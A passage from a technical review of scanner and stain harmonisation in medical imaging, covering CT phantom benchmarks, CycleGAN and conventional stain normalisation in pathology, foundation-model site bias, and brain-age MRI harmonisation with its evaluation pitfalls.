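In *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization*, Amirian, Bach and colleagues (2025) scanned the same type of printed phantom on 13 machines from four manufacturers at eight Swiss institutions. The machines covered 11 models, with two Siemens models appearing twice. They set the dose and other settings as similarly as each scanner allowed, then published the images so that others could test harmonisation methods on them.

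In their own tests, Amirian and colleagues resampled the images to a common voxel size, aligned them, and trained classifiers to recognise the four types of liver tissue, without using a harmonisation network. Classifiers trained on images from 12 scanners were about 99% accurate on the thirteenth, while those trained on images from only one scanner were 82 to 95% accurate, depending on the features. They write that the resampling acted as a basic form of harmonisation, but they give no results without it, so its contribution is unknown. Still, a more complicated method should at least do better than this one.

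The features still formed clear clusters by manufacturer and scanner, but the differences between tissues were larger, so the scanner effect did little harm to this task. The task was also much easier than recognising a metastasis in a new patient, because the classifiers were tested on a new scanner but on the same places in the same object they had trained on.

The benchmark also shows that images can have a high similarity score despite large differences in HU. Two of the Siemens scanners had an SSIM of 0.990, although their values typically differed by 51 HU. Repeat scans on either machine differed by only about 7 HU, yet their SSIM was only slightly higher, at about 0.995. A metastasis can differ from the surrounding liver by less than 51 HU. Some of the difference between the scanners may come from imperfect alignment at sharp edges, but this can't be determined from SSIM.

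The reason lies in the formula. If two images have the same mean and the same variance σ², SSIM reduces to

$$\text{SSIM} = 1 - \frac{\text{RMSE}^2}{2\sigma^2 + C}$$

where RMSE is the typical (root mean square) difference between voxels and *C* is a constant, set here to 8,100. In a region with strong contrast, where σ is 350 HU, an error of 50 HU still gives a score of 0.99. Amirian and colleagues conclude that harmonisation should focus on the tissue of interest, since scores for the whole image do not capture scanner differences well.

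### Correction based on the scanner's physics

Some scanner effects can be corrected without a trained network. The modulation transfer function (MTF) describes what fraction of the contrast a scanner preserves at each spatial frequency, from broad shapes to fine detail. Physicists can measure it with a phantom. To match one kernel to another, they separate the image into spatial frequencies *f* and multiply each by

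$$\frac{\text{MTF}_{\text{target}}(f)}{\text{MTF}_{\text{source}}(f)}$$

If a hard kernel preserves 80% of the contrast at some frequency and a soft kernel preserves 20%, the filter multiplies that frequency by 0.25. Both kernels preserve 100% at frequency zero, which represents the average brightness, so the average HU does not change. The filter is the same for every patient and does not depend on how many people at the target hospital have cancer. It can blur a small nodule, but it has no learned anatomy from which to add one.

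Converting a soft image to a hard one is more difficult. The same factor becomes 4, which amplifies noise as well as detail, and no factor can restore detail that the soft kernel removed completely. A generator can replace that detail only with plausible guesses. The filter also works less well with many modern reconstruction algorithms, because they smooth some areas more than others and a single MTF does not describe them fully.

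Khan, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of CT Intensity and Contrast Variability on Deep-Learning-Based Lung-Nodule Detection*, reviewed 100 studies and concluded that physics-based methods preserve HU most accurately. They report that AUC fell by 1 to 3% between scanners with these methods, while GANs raised AUC by 0.05 to 0.12. These figures cannot be used to rank the methods, because the first is the loss that remained after correction, the second is an improvement, and they come from different datasets and diagnostic models.

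Khan and colleagues judged the studies too different for a meta-analysis and found few direct comparisons between harmonisation methods. Only 5% of the studies used physics-based harmonisation, and 23% tested a model on data from several centres. The case for physics-based correction rests more on how it works than on these results. The correction needs records of the scanner settings, which many public datasets lack.

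A European accreditation programme called EARL sets common standards for PET calibration and reconstruction so that uptake values from different hospitals are comparable. Kaiser and colleagues write that AI harmonisation should build on these standards rather than replace them. Haberl and colleagues object that the standards rely on phantom scans, so they may not help with archived images. They also argue that simple smoothing filters may remove important features, whereas CycleGAN's cycle-consistency loss helps preserve diagnostic information. However, a generator can satisfy that loss by hiding a signal in the images it produces.

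### From phantoms to patients

Phantoms are useful for finding wrong values because their contents are known, but they are less useful for showing that a method is safe. Mali's GAN was trained and tested on images of the same object, so it never had to convert unfamiliar anatomy or an unusual tumour. Scans of a printed phantom also lack the effects of breathing, other movement and developing disease.

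The ink-and-paper phantom also cannot reproduce the low densities of lung. *Assessing radiomics feature stability with simulated CT acquisitions* gives the phantom's range as −100 to 1,000 HU. The range stops at −100 because nothing in the phantom can be less dense than the paper it is printed on. Healthy lung and the −950 HU threshold for emphysema are both far below that, so results from the printed liver cannot show whether a method preserves lung measurements.

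Reconstructing a patient's raw data twice, as Yadav and Krishnan did, provides both real anatomy and a known target. This works only within one scanner, because Krishnan and colleagues could not obtain a Siemens and a GE image from the same raw data. To compare manufacturers, they matched groups of different people by age, sex and smoking status.

People scanned with GE's standard kernel had 0.62 standard deviations less measured emphysema than the matched Siemens group before their scans were translated to the soft Siemens kernel, and 0.43 more afterwards. The network may have overcorrected, or the GE group may really have had more emphysema, and the data are not enough to tell which. The researchers left out Toshiba scans because their noise texture made them particularly difficult to match to the other manufacturers' images.

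## Pathology slides: a lung cancer model that failed on recut tissue

Pathologists can cut the same block of tissue twice and compare two stainings of almost identical tissue, much as radiologists compare two scans of a travelling subject. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of stain variation and color normalization for prognostic predictions in pathology*, did this with a model that predicts whether lung cancer will spread. The two batches of slides were cut from the same tumours about eight months apart. The model worked on new patients when their slides came from the batch it had trained on, but did hardly better than guessing on the other batch. Neither conventional colour correction nor CycleGAN restored its performance.

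### Two batches from the same tumours

The study covered 154 patients with non-small cell lung cancer. In 63 of them the cancer later spread to the central nervous system, and in the other 91 it did not return. One laboratory cut and stained a slide from each tumour, then cut another from the same block about eight months later, 10 to 20 micrometres away. Both times it used the routine stain, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which turns cell nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink. The first batch came out darker, which hid some of the detail inside the nuclei. The scanner effect, in the broad sense that includes the site, was therefore mainly a difference in staining.

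The model was an ordinary image network that processed 1,000 tiles, each 0.13 millimetres wide, from every slide. For training, the researchers labelled each tile with its patient's outcome. A patient's score was the median of the slide's tile scores. The researchers trained the model on 118 patients and tested it on the other 36, half of whom had cancer that spread. They did this three times with different test patients.

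They measured performance with the AUC, here the share of patient pairs, one from each group, that the model ranks in the right order. With 18 patients in each group, there are 324 pairs. An AUC of 0.81 means the model ranks about 262 of them correctly, and 0.53 means about 172, when guessing would get 162. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it would not have changed if paler staining had lowered every patient's score by the same amount. A new threshold partly helped the mammography detector on Philips images, but it could not have repaired this model because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

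| Correction of the test slides | Trained on first batch, tested on first | Trained on first, tested on recuts | Trained on recuts, tested on recuts | Trained on recuts, tested on first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Conventional (Vahadane) | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| CycleGAN | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.52 |

The Vahadane method separates the two dyes by using the way they absorb light:

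$$-\log\frac{I}{I_0} = W C$$

Here *I* is the light that passes through the tissue, *I*<sub>0</sub> is the light without tissue, *W* holds the colours of the two dyes, and *C* holds the amount of each dye at each pixel. The method rescales *C* and replaces *W* with the dye colours of the training slides. It can make a nucleus darker or paler but does not redraw the nucleus's outline. Two other conventional methods gave similar results.

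Lin and colleagues trained a separate CycleGAN for each test slide, to make its tiles look like tiles from the whole training set. The colours of the two batches then matched better, but the nuclei in the translated recuts looked darker, larger and more irregular than those in the first batch. Pathologists associate such nuclei with more aggressive cancer, so this hallucination could matter. The researchers judged it by eye from example images and did not measure the nuclei.

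### Whether CycleGAN's errors caused the failure

The model had already failed on the recuts before anyone translated them, so the altered nuclei cannot have caused that failure. At most, they kept its performance from recovering, and even this is doubtful, because performance did not recover with the Vahadane method either, which leaves the shape of nuclei unchanged.

The way the CycleGANs were trained gave good reason to expect damage. Each one matched a single patient's tissue to tissue from 118 people, of whom 45 had cancer that spread. If every tile from a patient whose cancer spread shows some sign of that risk, the sign appears in 100% of that patient's tiles but 38% of the target tiles. By the earlier formula, a perfect match would then erase at least 62% of the patient's signs. But the test slides from the model's own batch went through the same process and their AUC rose from 0.81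 to 0.93, so CycleGAN cannot have removed most of the useful information from them. It may have done more harm to the recuts, where it had larger colour differences to correct.

The cohort is too small to establish whether CycleGAN improved cross-batch performance. For a model that guesses at random, an AUC from 18 patients in each group has a standard error of about 0.10, or about 0.06 when averaged over three separate test groups. The rise from 0.53 to 0.61 after CycleGAN could therefore be chance or a modest real benefit. The fall from 0.81 to 0.53 is much too large to be chance.

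A likelier explanation is that the model relied on fine detail specific to its own batch. The laboratory prepared each batch within about a day, so its slides were unusually uniform. The researchers rotated, flipped and cropped the training tiles but did not vary their colours, and they trained each model on only one batch. As a result, nothing in the training discouraged the model from using features that would change with the next round of staining. Both sets of slides contained useful information, since models trained on either batch could predict the outcome within that batch.

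The gap between the cuts probably matters less. It is 10 to 20 micrometres, about the width of a cell, so the two slides show many different nuclei but the same kind of tissue. The score also combines 1,000 tiles, which should average out small local differences.

Correcting only the test slides is a more serious weakness of the design. The model was trained on unaltered images, then tested on images that contained whatever traces the correction had left. A fairer test would also have corrected the training slides, so that the model could learn to ignore those traces.

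Lin and colleagues conclude that researchers may need to abandon conventional staining and use microscopes that image unstained tissue. Their results don't establish this, because the team tested two batches from one laboratory and did not try training on both batches together or on artificially recoloured slides.

### A model that CycleGAN did rescue

Runz, Rusche and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization of HE-stained histological images using cycle consistent generative adversarial networks*, had much better results. They trained a network to recognise cancer in tiles from Camelyon16, a public collection of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients, then tested it on lymph node slides from their own institute. They measured agreement with the correct labels using Cohen's kappa:

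$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of tiles on which the network and the labels agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. On the institute's original slides kappa was 0.00, no better than guessing. After CycleGAN gave those slides the appearance of Camelyon16, it was 0.54. The paper describes this as an increase of more than 50%, but a percentage increase from zero has no meaning, and the gain is better described as 0.54 points. Half the tiles showed cancer, so it corresponds to a rise in accuracy from 50% to about 77%. On Camelyon16's own test tiles, kappa was 0.85.

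The researchers also translated the Camelyon16 training tiles to look like their institute's slides and trained a new network on them. On untranslated slides from the institute, that network scored 0.55, practically the same as the result from translating the institute's slides instead. In this case, errors in the translated training images did no more harm than errors in translated test images.

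CycleGAN may have succeeded here and not in the lung study for two reasons. First, about half the tiles showed cancer in both collections (52% and 50%), so the adversarial loss put little pressure on the generator to add or remove cancer. Second, the task was easier because cancer changes a lymph node visibly. Human pathologists can barely predict the spread of lung cancer from a slide, so the lung model must depend on subtler features. Runz and colleagues did not compare CycleGAN with a conventional method such as Vahadane's on this task, so a simpler correction might have worked as well. They also warn that translation can lose structure when the two scanners differ in resolution.

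Other work supports using CycleGAN to correct staining differences. *Generative Adversarial Networks in Digital Pathology* (Tschuchnig, Oostingh and Gadermayr, 2020) describes a kidney study in which CycleGAN normalisation worked so well that artificially varying the training colours brought no further benefit. But the paper also notes that CycleGAN can alter texture as well as colour.

### One block, 66 laboratories

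Comparisons with conventional methods have been less favourable. *Staining normalization in histopathology* (Khan, Härkönen and colleagues, 2026) used sections from the same blocks of skin, kidney and colon, which 66 laboratories stained and a single scanner imaged. Histogram matching came closest to the reference slide overall. CycleGAN was reasonably close, but one version added spurious features in empty areas of fat and at some tissue borders.

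Conventional methods made errors too. Vahadane's method had the highest structural similarity to the original slides, at 0.99 for colon, but it removed the blue of the haematoxylin and turned nearly everything pink. Histogram matching had an advantage because every section came from the same block, so the correct proportions of blue and pink were nearly the same on every slide. That would rarely be true in a hospital, where matching a slide packed with tumour nuclei to one with few nuclei would remove some of the blue. CycleGAN was at a disadvantage because it had only one slide per laboratory to train on.

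Jabar, Torkpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Color Normalization Methods in Histopathology*, tested whether better-looking corrections produce better models. They trained a separate network with each of 11 methods to find and classify nuclei, then tested it on six other datasets. Structural similarity between the nuclei before and after correction ranged from 0.75 to 0.99, with CycleGAN at 0.91. Yet the networks' average scores for finding, outlining and classifying nuclei were all between 0.33 and 0.34 out of 1. The datasets also differed in magnification, tissue and labelling, which colour correction cannot fix, and these differences may have hidden any effect of damaged nuclei.

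Their test of blank areas is easier to interpret, because they painted parts of the slides almost white before correction and so knew what the output there should be. StainGAN (a version of CycleGAN) and two other generative methods coloured more than half of the blank area and added texture to it. The ordinary CycleGAN changed the colour only slightly.

### Changing the stain as well as its colour

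A generator has more chances to make errors when it imitates a different stain. Kidney specialists use special stains to show structures that H&E shows poorly, such as the basement membrane, a thin sheet beneath the cells that line each kidney tubule. In *Deep learning-based transformation of H&E stained tissues into special stains* (2021), de Haan, Zhang and colleagues trained networks to produce three of these stains from an H&E image.

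When de Haan and colleagues tried CycleGAN, it confused the basement membrane with the brush border, a fringe on the opposite side of the same cells. The PAS stain colours the basement membrane magenta and the Jones stain colours it black, while both colour the brush border only lightly. Confusing the two could mislead a pathologist looking for damage to the membrane. CycleGAN did much better with Masson's trichrome, probably because it resembles H&E more closely. This supports distinguishing stain imitation from colour correction. A network correcting the colour of an H&E slide works with structures that are already visible, whereas one imitating PAS or Jones must infer where a poorly visible structure lies. The basement-membrane errors therefore don't show how often CycleGAN goes wrong in ordinary colour correction, and de Haan and colleagues give no error rate even for their own task.

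Training on exactly matched pairs avoided the confusion. The researchers could not stain one section in several ways, so they used another network to generate both H&E and special-stain versions from the same image of unstained tissue. Three pathologists then diagnosed 58 patients, first from H&E alone and later with three artificial special stains added. On average, the added stains improved 22.4% of the diagnoses and worsened 11.5%. Real special stains improved 25.8% and worsened 7.4%. Some of the worsened diagnoses were the pathologists' mistakes, but others probably came from errors in the images, such as blood clots that were too pale. Paired training had not eliminated synthesis artefacts, so automatic checks for staining errors would still be useful.

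The same team did use CycleGANs to vary the colours of the network's H&E training images. The target image stayed the same, so the network could not learn a false version of the special stain from the CycleGANs.

### Protecting the nuclei

Newer methods penalise changes to the tissue directly. Chattoraj, Pratiher and colleagues (2026), in *SemaNorm*, start with an original image *x* and strongly distort its colours to make a copy, *x*′. They then train a network *G* to restore the original by minimising

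$$\lVert G(x') - x\rVert_1 + 0.5\,\bigl[1 - \cos\bigl(F(G(x')), F(x)\bigr)\bigr] + 0.5\,\lVert S(G(x')) - S(x)\rVert_1$$

The first term compares pixels. In the second, *F* is a large pathology network that converts each image to features, and the cosine is 1 when the two sets of features point in the same direction. In the third, *S* is a map of where nuclei are likely to be. The researchers made the distorted copy, so the correct answer is always known. Training also uses no discriminator and no target group of patients to match, so removing a tumour never lowers the loss.

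In a test on lymph node tiles from a hospital absent from training, a cancer classifier was right 78.1% of the time without normalisation, 85.7% with Macenko's conventional method and 91.6% with SemaNorm. On separate bowel cancer images, 94% of nuclei still matched after SemaNorm, compared with 88% after Macenko. Removing SemaNorm's nuclei term lowered the share of matching nuclei to 87% and the classifier's accuracy to 89.2%, which suggests that preserving nuclei helped the diagnosis a little.

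However, Chattoraj and colleagues did not compare SemaNorm with CycleGAN or any other learned normaliser. SemaNorm's training also depends on artificial colour changes, which may not cover every difference between laboratories. Mistakes by the network that locates nuclei could also carry over. Nobody has shown that such a method would fix a model like the one in the lung study, whose task is much subtler than recognising cancer in a lymph node.

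Overall accuracy can also rise while accuracy on one type of tissue falls. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Histopathology Image Normalization via Latent Manifold Compaction*, trained a classifier on prostate biopsies and tested it on slides of surgically removed prostates. The classifier was right 25.4% of the time with Macenko's method and 29.1% with StainFuser, which uses a diffusion model. StainFuser raised accuracy on benign tissue from 12.6% to 65.4% but lowered it on one grade of cancer, Gleason 3, from 57.8% to 2.5%. The results do not show whether StainFuser changed the cancer itself in the images or only its colours. A hospital choosing between the two methods by overall accuracy would have picked StainFuser, even though the classifier then misclassified nearly all the Gleason 3 cancer.

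### Large pathology models and the hospital of origin

Foundation models are large networks trained on huge numbers of slides, mostly without labels. Other developers then use the models' features for many tasks. Lin and colleagues repeated their experiment with one such model, Prov-GigaPath, and it also failed to carry over from one batch to the other, even though training on such varied slides might be expected to make stain normalisation unnecessary.

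*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten of these models. The hospital was easier to identify from their features than the type of cancer. When classifiers built on the features made errors, they often mistook an image for a different type of cancer from the same hospital. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the hospital could be predicted with 93 to 99% accuracy for all but one of the ten.

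Newer models still have this problem. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, found that none of the 20 models they evaluated was fully robust. Their robustness index measures whether the images with the most similar features to a given image tend to share its biology or its hospital. The scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports that even models that usually group images by biology group some of them by hospital, which an average score can hide.

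Information about the hospital does harm only if a diagnostic model uses it. To test whether models do, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, built training sets from two hospitals and gradually strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis, from none to complete. The test sets had no such link. Across six foundation models and four datasets, accuracy generally fell as the link grew stronger, so the classifiers had been using the hospital as a shortcut. Two models trained on text as well as images, CONCH and KEEP, lost little accuracy on breast cancer.

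Correcting the features with ComBat did not reliably help. It lowered the overall score in 34 of the 48 combinations tested, and the average change across all 48 was a drop of 0.63 percentage points. Scores almost always fell for breast cancer but often rose for the lymph node dataset. Carretero and colleagues suggest that ComBat may remove some information useful for diagnosis. It is also unclear whether removing information about a scan's origin helps brain MRI models.

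*Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme test. All the healthy training tissue came from one Dutch hospital and all the tumours from another, and the test set reversed this. Classifiers built on the usual foundation models had learned to recognise the hospital, so they ranked nearly every pair of tumour and healthy samples in the wrong order. Their AUC fell almost to zero, which is worse than guessing. Macenko normalisation helped only partly. The researchers also had a general-purpose AI model describe the tissue in words, leaving out colour and brightness, and classified the descriptions instead. This method stayed nearly perfectly accurate even in the reversed test, although on lung cancer slides it also got worse as the link between hospital and diagnosis grew.

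Models perform better when their training data includes some of the variation found in the images they will be used on. In a study of soft tissue tumours, *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN performed fairly well despite changes in stain and scanner, especially after the researchers added a few differently stained slides to the training set. The lung cancer model was trained without any such slides.

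## Brain age and Alzheimer's disease: what accuracy gains prove

Some of the best results for image translation come from networks that estimate a person's age from a brain scan. Researchers treat the gap between this estimate and the person's real age as a marker of brain health. The task is convenient for testing harmonisation because hospitals record every patient's age and no expert has to outline anything by hand. In the largest of these studies, translation more than halved the error in estimated age on scans from hospitals not represented in the training data.

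### Brain age at hospitals new to the age model

In *Deep Generative Medical Image Harmonization for Improving Cross‐Site Generalization*, Bashyam, Doshi and colleagues (2022) collected brain scans of 8,876 people from six sites. They trained an age-estimation model on 2,739 people from one site and tested it on the other 6,137. They used StarGAN v2, a GAN whose single generator can produce many appearances, to redraw the scans to match one reference appearance. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average gap in years between estimated and real age.

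| Test | No harmonisation | Histogram matching | StarGAN v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age model trained on one site | 15.81 | 11.86 | 7.21 |
| Multi-site test, average of five unseen sites | 9.78 | 7.74 | 5.32 |

Histogram matching achieved 46% of the total improvement in both tests. A study that compares translation only with untouched scans may therefore credit the generator with gains that a much simpler method could also produce.

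The test hospitals were new to the age model but not to StarGAN, which had trained on scans of all 8,876 people. A hospital with a large archive could also train the generator on its own scans, but the result does not show how well the generator would handle the first scan from a new machine. The benefit was also uneven. In the multi-site test, the error after translation averaged 5.32 years, with a standard deviation of 4.07 years across sites.

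The mean absolute error can also fall when a generator removes information about age. If the people at a hospital are evenly spread in age between 40 and 60, a model that predicts 50 for everyone has a mean absolute error of only five years. A generator that made every brain look middle-aged could therefore reduce a large error. The correlation between estimated and real age, which Bashyam and colleagues also calculated, would be low in that case.

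Roca and colleagues (2023) also found that translation improved age estimates when a model trained on scans from one site processed scans from others. Translation still helped when they trained the age model on scans from many sites. They had not assumed it would, because a model trained on a large and varied set of scans might already separate the effects of age from those of the scanner.

### A loss that protects structure

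Caldera, Cavinato and Ieva (2025), in *Scanner-Agnostic MRI Harmonization via SSIM-Guided Disentanglement*, separate a scan's anatomy from its style, as HACA3 does, but add a loss based on SSIM. This similarity score is the product of three terms, which compare average brightness, contrast and structure. The structure term is

$$s(x,y) = \frac{\sigma_{xy} + C}{\sigma_x\sigma_y + C}$$

where σ<sub>xy</sub> measures how far the two images brighten and darken in the same places, σ<sub>x</sub> and σ<sub>y</sub> are their standard deviations, and *C* is a small constant. Doubling the contrast of one image hardly changes *s*, but moving an edge lowers it.

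During training, the network generates each scan once in its own style and once in a new style, and the loss penalises any fall in *s* between the two. The contrast can then change while the edges stay in place. Unlike the cycle-consistency loss, this loss checks the translated image directly. On average, *s* was about 0.97 between a scan and its harmonised version, compared with 0.68 between scans of different people. Large changes to the anatomy are therefore unlikely, though small lesions could still have been lost.

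Caldera and colleagues trained the harmoniser on 655 scans of healthy people from Siemens and Philips machines. They then trained two kinds of diagnostic model, each once on original scans and once on harmonised scans. One estimated age in ABIDE, a collection of scans from 1,112 people with and without autism at 17 sites. The other distinguished Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. With harmonised scans, the age error fell from 5.36 to 3.30 years, and the AUC for Alzheimer's rose from 0.78 to 0.85. These gains are for the best of three target appearances, but the other two also brought improvements.

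Caldera, Cavinato and Ieva (2026) revised these results in the journal version and added three methods for comparison. STGAN redraws scans in the style of a reference scan, DISARM is an earlier method by the same team, and IGUANe is Roca's method for 11 scanners. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on patients and accuracy on healthy people.

| Scans | Age error (years) | AUC for Alzheimer's | Balanced accuracy for Alzheimer's |
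|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.08 | 0.857 | 0.783 |
| SSIM-guided method, no specific target scanner | 2.81 | 0.899 | 0.832 |
| DISARM | 3.17 | 0.884 | 0.785 |
| STGAN | 3.19 | 0.875 | 0.789 |
| IGUANe | 3.29 | 0.857 | 0.767 |

All four methods improved the age estimates, but only the new one clearly improved both measures for Alzheimer's. The comparison is somewhat uneven because STGAN and IGUANe processed scans with the skull removed, while the other two methods kept it. Neither version of the paper tested histogram matching.

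The error on the original scans fell from 5.36 to 4.08 years between the two versions, although both used the same 1,112 people and neither figure involves harmonisation. That drop of 1.28 years is about the same as the 1.27-year improvement from harmonisation in the journal version. Details of how researchers train and test an age model can evidently matter as much as harmonising the scans.

The harmoniser had not trained on any GE scans. However, the researchers divided the people into five groups at random rather than by hospital, and tested the age and Alzheimer's models on each group after training them on the other four. The models had therefore usually trained on other scans from the same machines. The accuracy gains show that harmonisation helped the models learn from a mixed collection of scans, but not that the models would work at a new hospital.

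### A scanner new to both networks

Scholz, Erdur and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Anatomy-Contrast Disentanglement*, ran a stricter test, in which neither their harmoniser nor the age model had been trained on scans from the test scanner. Their harmoniser is a contrastive diffusion autoencoder. Like HACA3, it gives each scan separate codes for anatomy and contrast, but it uses a diffusion model to generate the new image from them.

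To separate the anatomy and contrast codes, the method artificially alters the brightness of scans from nine people in nine ways each, which gives 81 images. Training makes the anatomy codes similar for images of the same person and different for images of different people. It also makes the contrast codes similar for images with the same alteration. To harmonise a scan, the method replaces its contrast code with the average code of the target scanner's images. Training doesn't require travelling subjects or several types of scan per person.

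The age model learned from scans made on Philips machines at two hospitals. Scholz and colleagues then tested it on scans from a GE machine at a third site, with and without translating them to look like scans from one of the first two. They measured performance with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where *y*<sub>i</sub> is a person's age, ŷ<sub>i</sub> the estimate and ȳ the average age. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always guesses the average age scores 0. Without harmonisation *R*² was 0.58, and with the new method it was 0.69. HACA3 made no real difference, at 0.57.

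CycleGAN lowered *R*² to −6.53, which means the age model's squared errors on the translated scans were about 7.5 times as large as those from guessing the average age for everyone. This CycleGAN had trained only on scans from the two Philips hospitals, and the usual procedure would have been to retrain it for the GE machine. Even so, the result shows that translation can fail badly on scans from an unfamiliar machine.

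The gain from 0.58 to 0.69 comes from one slice per person from one scanner, and Scholz and colleagues report no margin of error for it. The public collection they used has only about 74 scans from that machine, judging by Caldera's count. The experiment also included a diffusion autoencoder without the separate codes. On travelling subjects, this model matched the target's brightness but changed the size of the ventricles and the shape of the brain's folds, so using a diffusion model is not enough to preserve anatomy.

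### When translation brings no gain

Harmonisation has less to correct if an age model's training data includes every scanner. Avci and colleagues tested this with ten travelling subjects, training an age model on nine and testing it on the tenth, in rotation. The error was 8.80 years on the original scans, 8.89 after harmonisation with their own method (DIST-CLIP), 8.96 with TUMSyn and 9.13 with HACA3. A model trained on only nine people is too crude to detect a small loss of information about age, so these figures cannot show that the methods are harmless.

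Avci and colleagues also trained Alzheimer's classifiers on Siemens scans of 1,042 people and tested them on GE scans of 260 others, 39 of whom had the disease. Balanced accuracy was 0.60 with the original scans and 0.65 with DIST-CLIP's anatomy maps, the internal description from which it redraws a scan. The difference was not statistically significant.

The anatomy maps raised accuracy by a significant 12% or so when the classifiers were tested on other Siemens scans. The maps helped even when the manufacturer stayed the same, perhaps because they are simpler to learn from. A gain in accuracy after harmonisation therefore does not prove that the scanner effect had been lowering accuracy.

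### Altered anatomy with the original label

A synthesis artefact can affect a diagnostic model in at least three ways. The label may no longer fit the image, the image may lack fine detail, or the model may learn to rely on the generator's texture as a shortcut.

A label most obviously stops matching its scan when the generator erases a tumour, but labels that describe the whole scan, such as age, can also stop matching. Suppose a generator makes every 70-year-old's brain look 60. An age model trained on the translated scans learns to predict 70 for a brain that looks 60, so it overestimates a real 60-year-old's age by ten years on an untranslated scan.

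If the researchers also translate the test scans, the error disappears from their results. The 70-year-olds in the test set now look 60, like those in the training set, so the model correctly predicts 70. The test shows perfect accuracy even though the generator has changed the anatomy in the scans. The model can compensate in this way only if the changes are consistent and leave different patients distinguishable. If the generator makes ill and healthy people look the same, no later model can tell them apart from visible anatomy.

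A harmoniser may treat signs of disease as part of the scanner's style and alter them. Avci and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own method, which only partly separates disease from style. Caldera's harmoniser was trained only on scans of healthy people, so it could have made Alzheimer's patients' scans look healthier. But the rise in AUC suggests that it preserved the main signs of the disease.

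### Lost detail

Generators often smooth images. Averaging each voxel with its 26 neighbours cuts the contrast of a one-voxel lesion to 1/27 of its original value, but hardly changes a ventricle 20 voxels wide. Ageing and Alzheimer's disease both alter large structures, so a model can estimate age well from images in which the smallest lesions have faded. Models for other tasks depend more on fine detail, probably including the lung cancer model that failed on recut tissue.

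Severe smoothing can damage large structures as well. In Avci's tests, TUMSyn often smoothed scans too much and added grid-like artefacts. The researchers converted T1 scans of 20 hospital patients to T2 and used the program SynthSeg to outline the brain structures. Compared with outlines from the patients' real T2 scans, the Dice overlap score was only 0.38 for TUMSyn and 0.78 for DIST-CLIP. On a research collection that TUMSyn had trained on, all the methods scored between 0.88 and 0.90. Changing the type of scan is harder than changing the scanner, but the contrast between the two collections also suggests that methods can perform much worse on unfamiliar data.

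### A texture that gives away the answer

Many generators leave a recognisable texture in their images. *Diffusion Probabilistic Models beat GANs on Medical Images* (2022) describes an artificial grid pattern in some GAN images of tissue. Its diffusion model did not produce the grid, but chest X-rays from both types of network had blurred lettering and misshapen pacemakers. These images were generated from scratch, but translation networks can leave traces too, as TUMSyn did. Such a texture is harmless if it appears equally often in images of ill and healthy patients, but a model trained on the images can use it as a shortcut if it is linked to the diagnosis.

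Suppose two hospitals each contribute 100 scans. Eighty of the patients at the first hospital are ill, compared with 20 at the second. The developers translate only the first hospital's scans, to match the second's.

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital, translated | 80 | 20 |
| Second hospital, not translated | 20 | 80 |

A model that labels every translated scan ill and every other scan healthy is right about 80 people at each hospital, so it is 80% accurate without using any anatomy. It will do equally well on a test set drawn from the same two hospitals. On new, untranslated scans, it labels everyone healthy and misses every ill patient, but it would still be 90% accurate at a hospital where 10% of patients are ill.

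A real model would probably combine the texture with the anatomy, which can also cause missed diagnoses. Among the untranslated training scans, healthy people outnumber ill people four to one. Suppose a new patient's scan is also untranslated and shows anatomy three times as likely in someone ill as in someone healthy. If half of all patients are ill, the correct odds are three to one in favour of illness. A model that has learned to use the texture multiplies these odds by a quarter, giving 0.75 to one, or a 43% probability of illness, so it classifies the patient as healthy.

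Leaving the scans alone would not solve the problem, because the model could then recognise the first hospital by its scanner instead.

In *Synthetic Simplicity*, Babu, Sathish and colleagues (2024) produced this kind of failure on purpose. They trained a network to distinguish two standard ultrasound views of the heart, one showing two chambers and the other four. In the most extreme version, all the two-chamber training images were real and all the four-chamber images came from a diffusion model. The network did well on new images that followed the same pattern, but its accuracy was almost zero on images that reversed it, such as real four-chamber views. It had learned to tell real images from artificial ones, even though the artificial ones looked realistic.

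The effect disappeared when each view had about as many real images as artificial ones. The same experiment with handwritten digits gave similar results, but accuracy fell more gradually as the link grew stronger. Babu and colleagues suggest that the heart views are harder to tell apart, so the model is more likely to rely on the easy clue. If so, subtle diagnoses may be especially vulnerable.

### Passing every image through the same generator

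In the two-hospital example, the developers could run the second hospital's scans through the same generator, even though these already have the target appearance. Every training image then has the generator's texture, so the texture no longer indicates who is ill. They could instead balance the groups by taking 20 ill and 20 healthy people from each hospital, but this would discard 120 of the 200 scans.

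Scans from every site have to go through the same network. Yang and colleagues point out that CycleGAN needs a separate model for each pair of sites, and separate models could leave different textures. StarGAN and Caldera's method avoid this with one generator for all sites. Caldera and colleagues also passed all the scans through their generator before training, so a simple contrast between translated and untranslated scans cannot explain their gains.

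The diagnostic model has been trained only on the generator's output, so new patients' scans must also go through the generator. An update to the generator could then cause the same problems as a new scanner.

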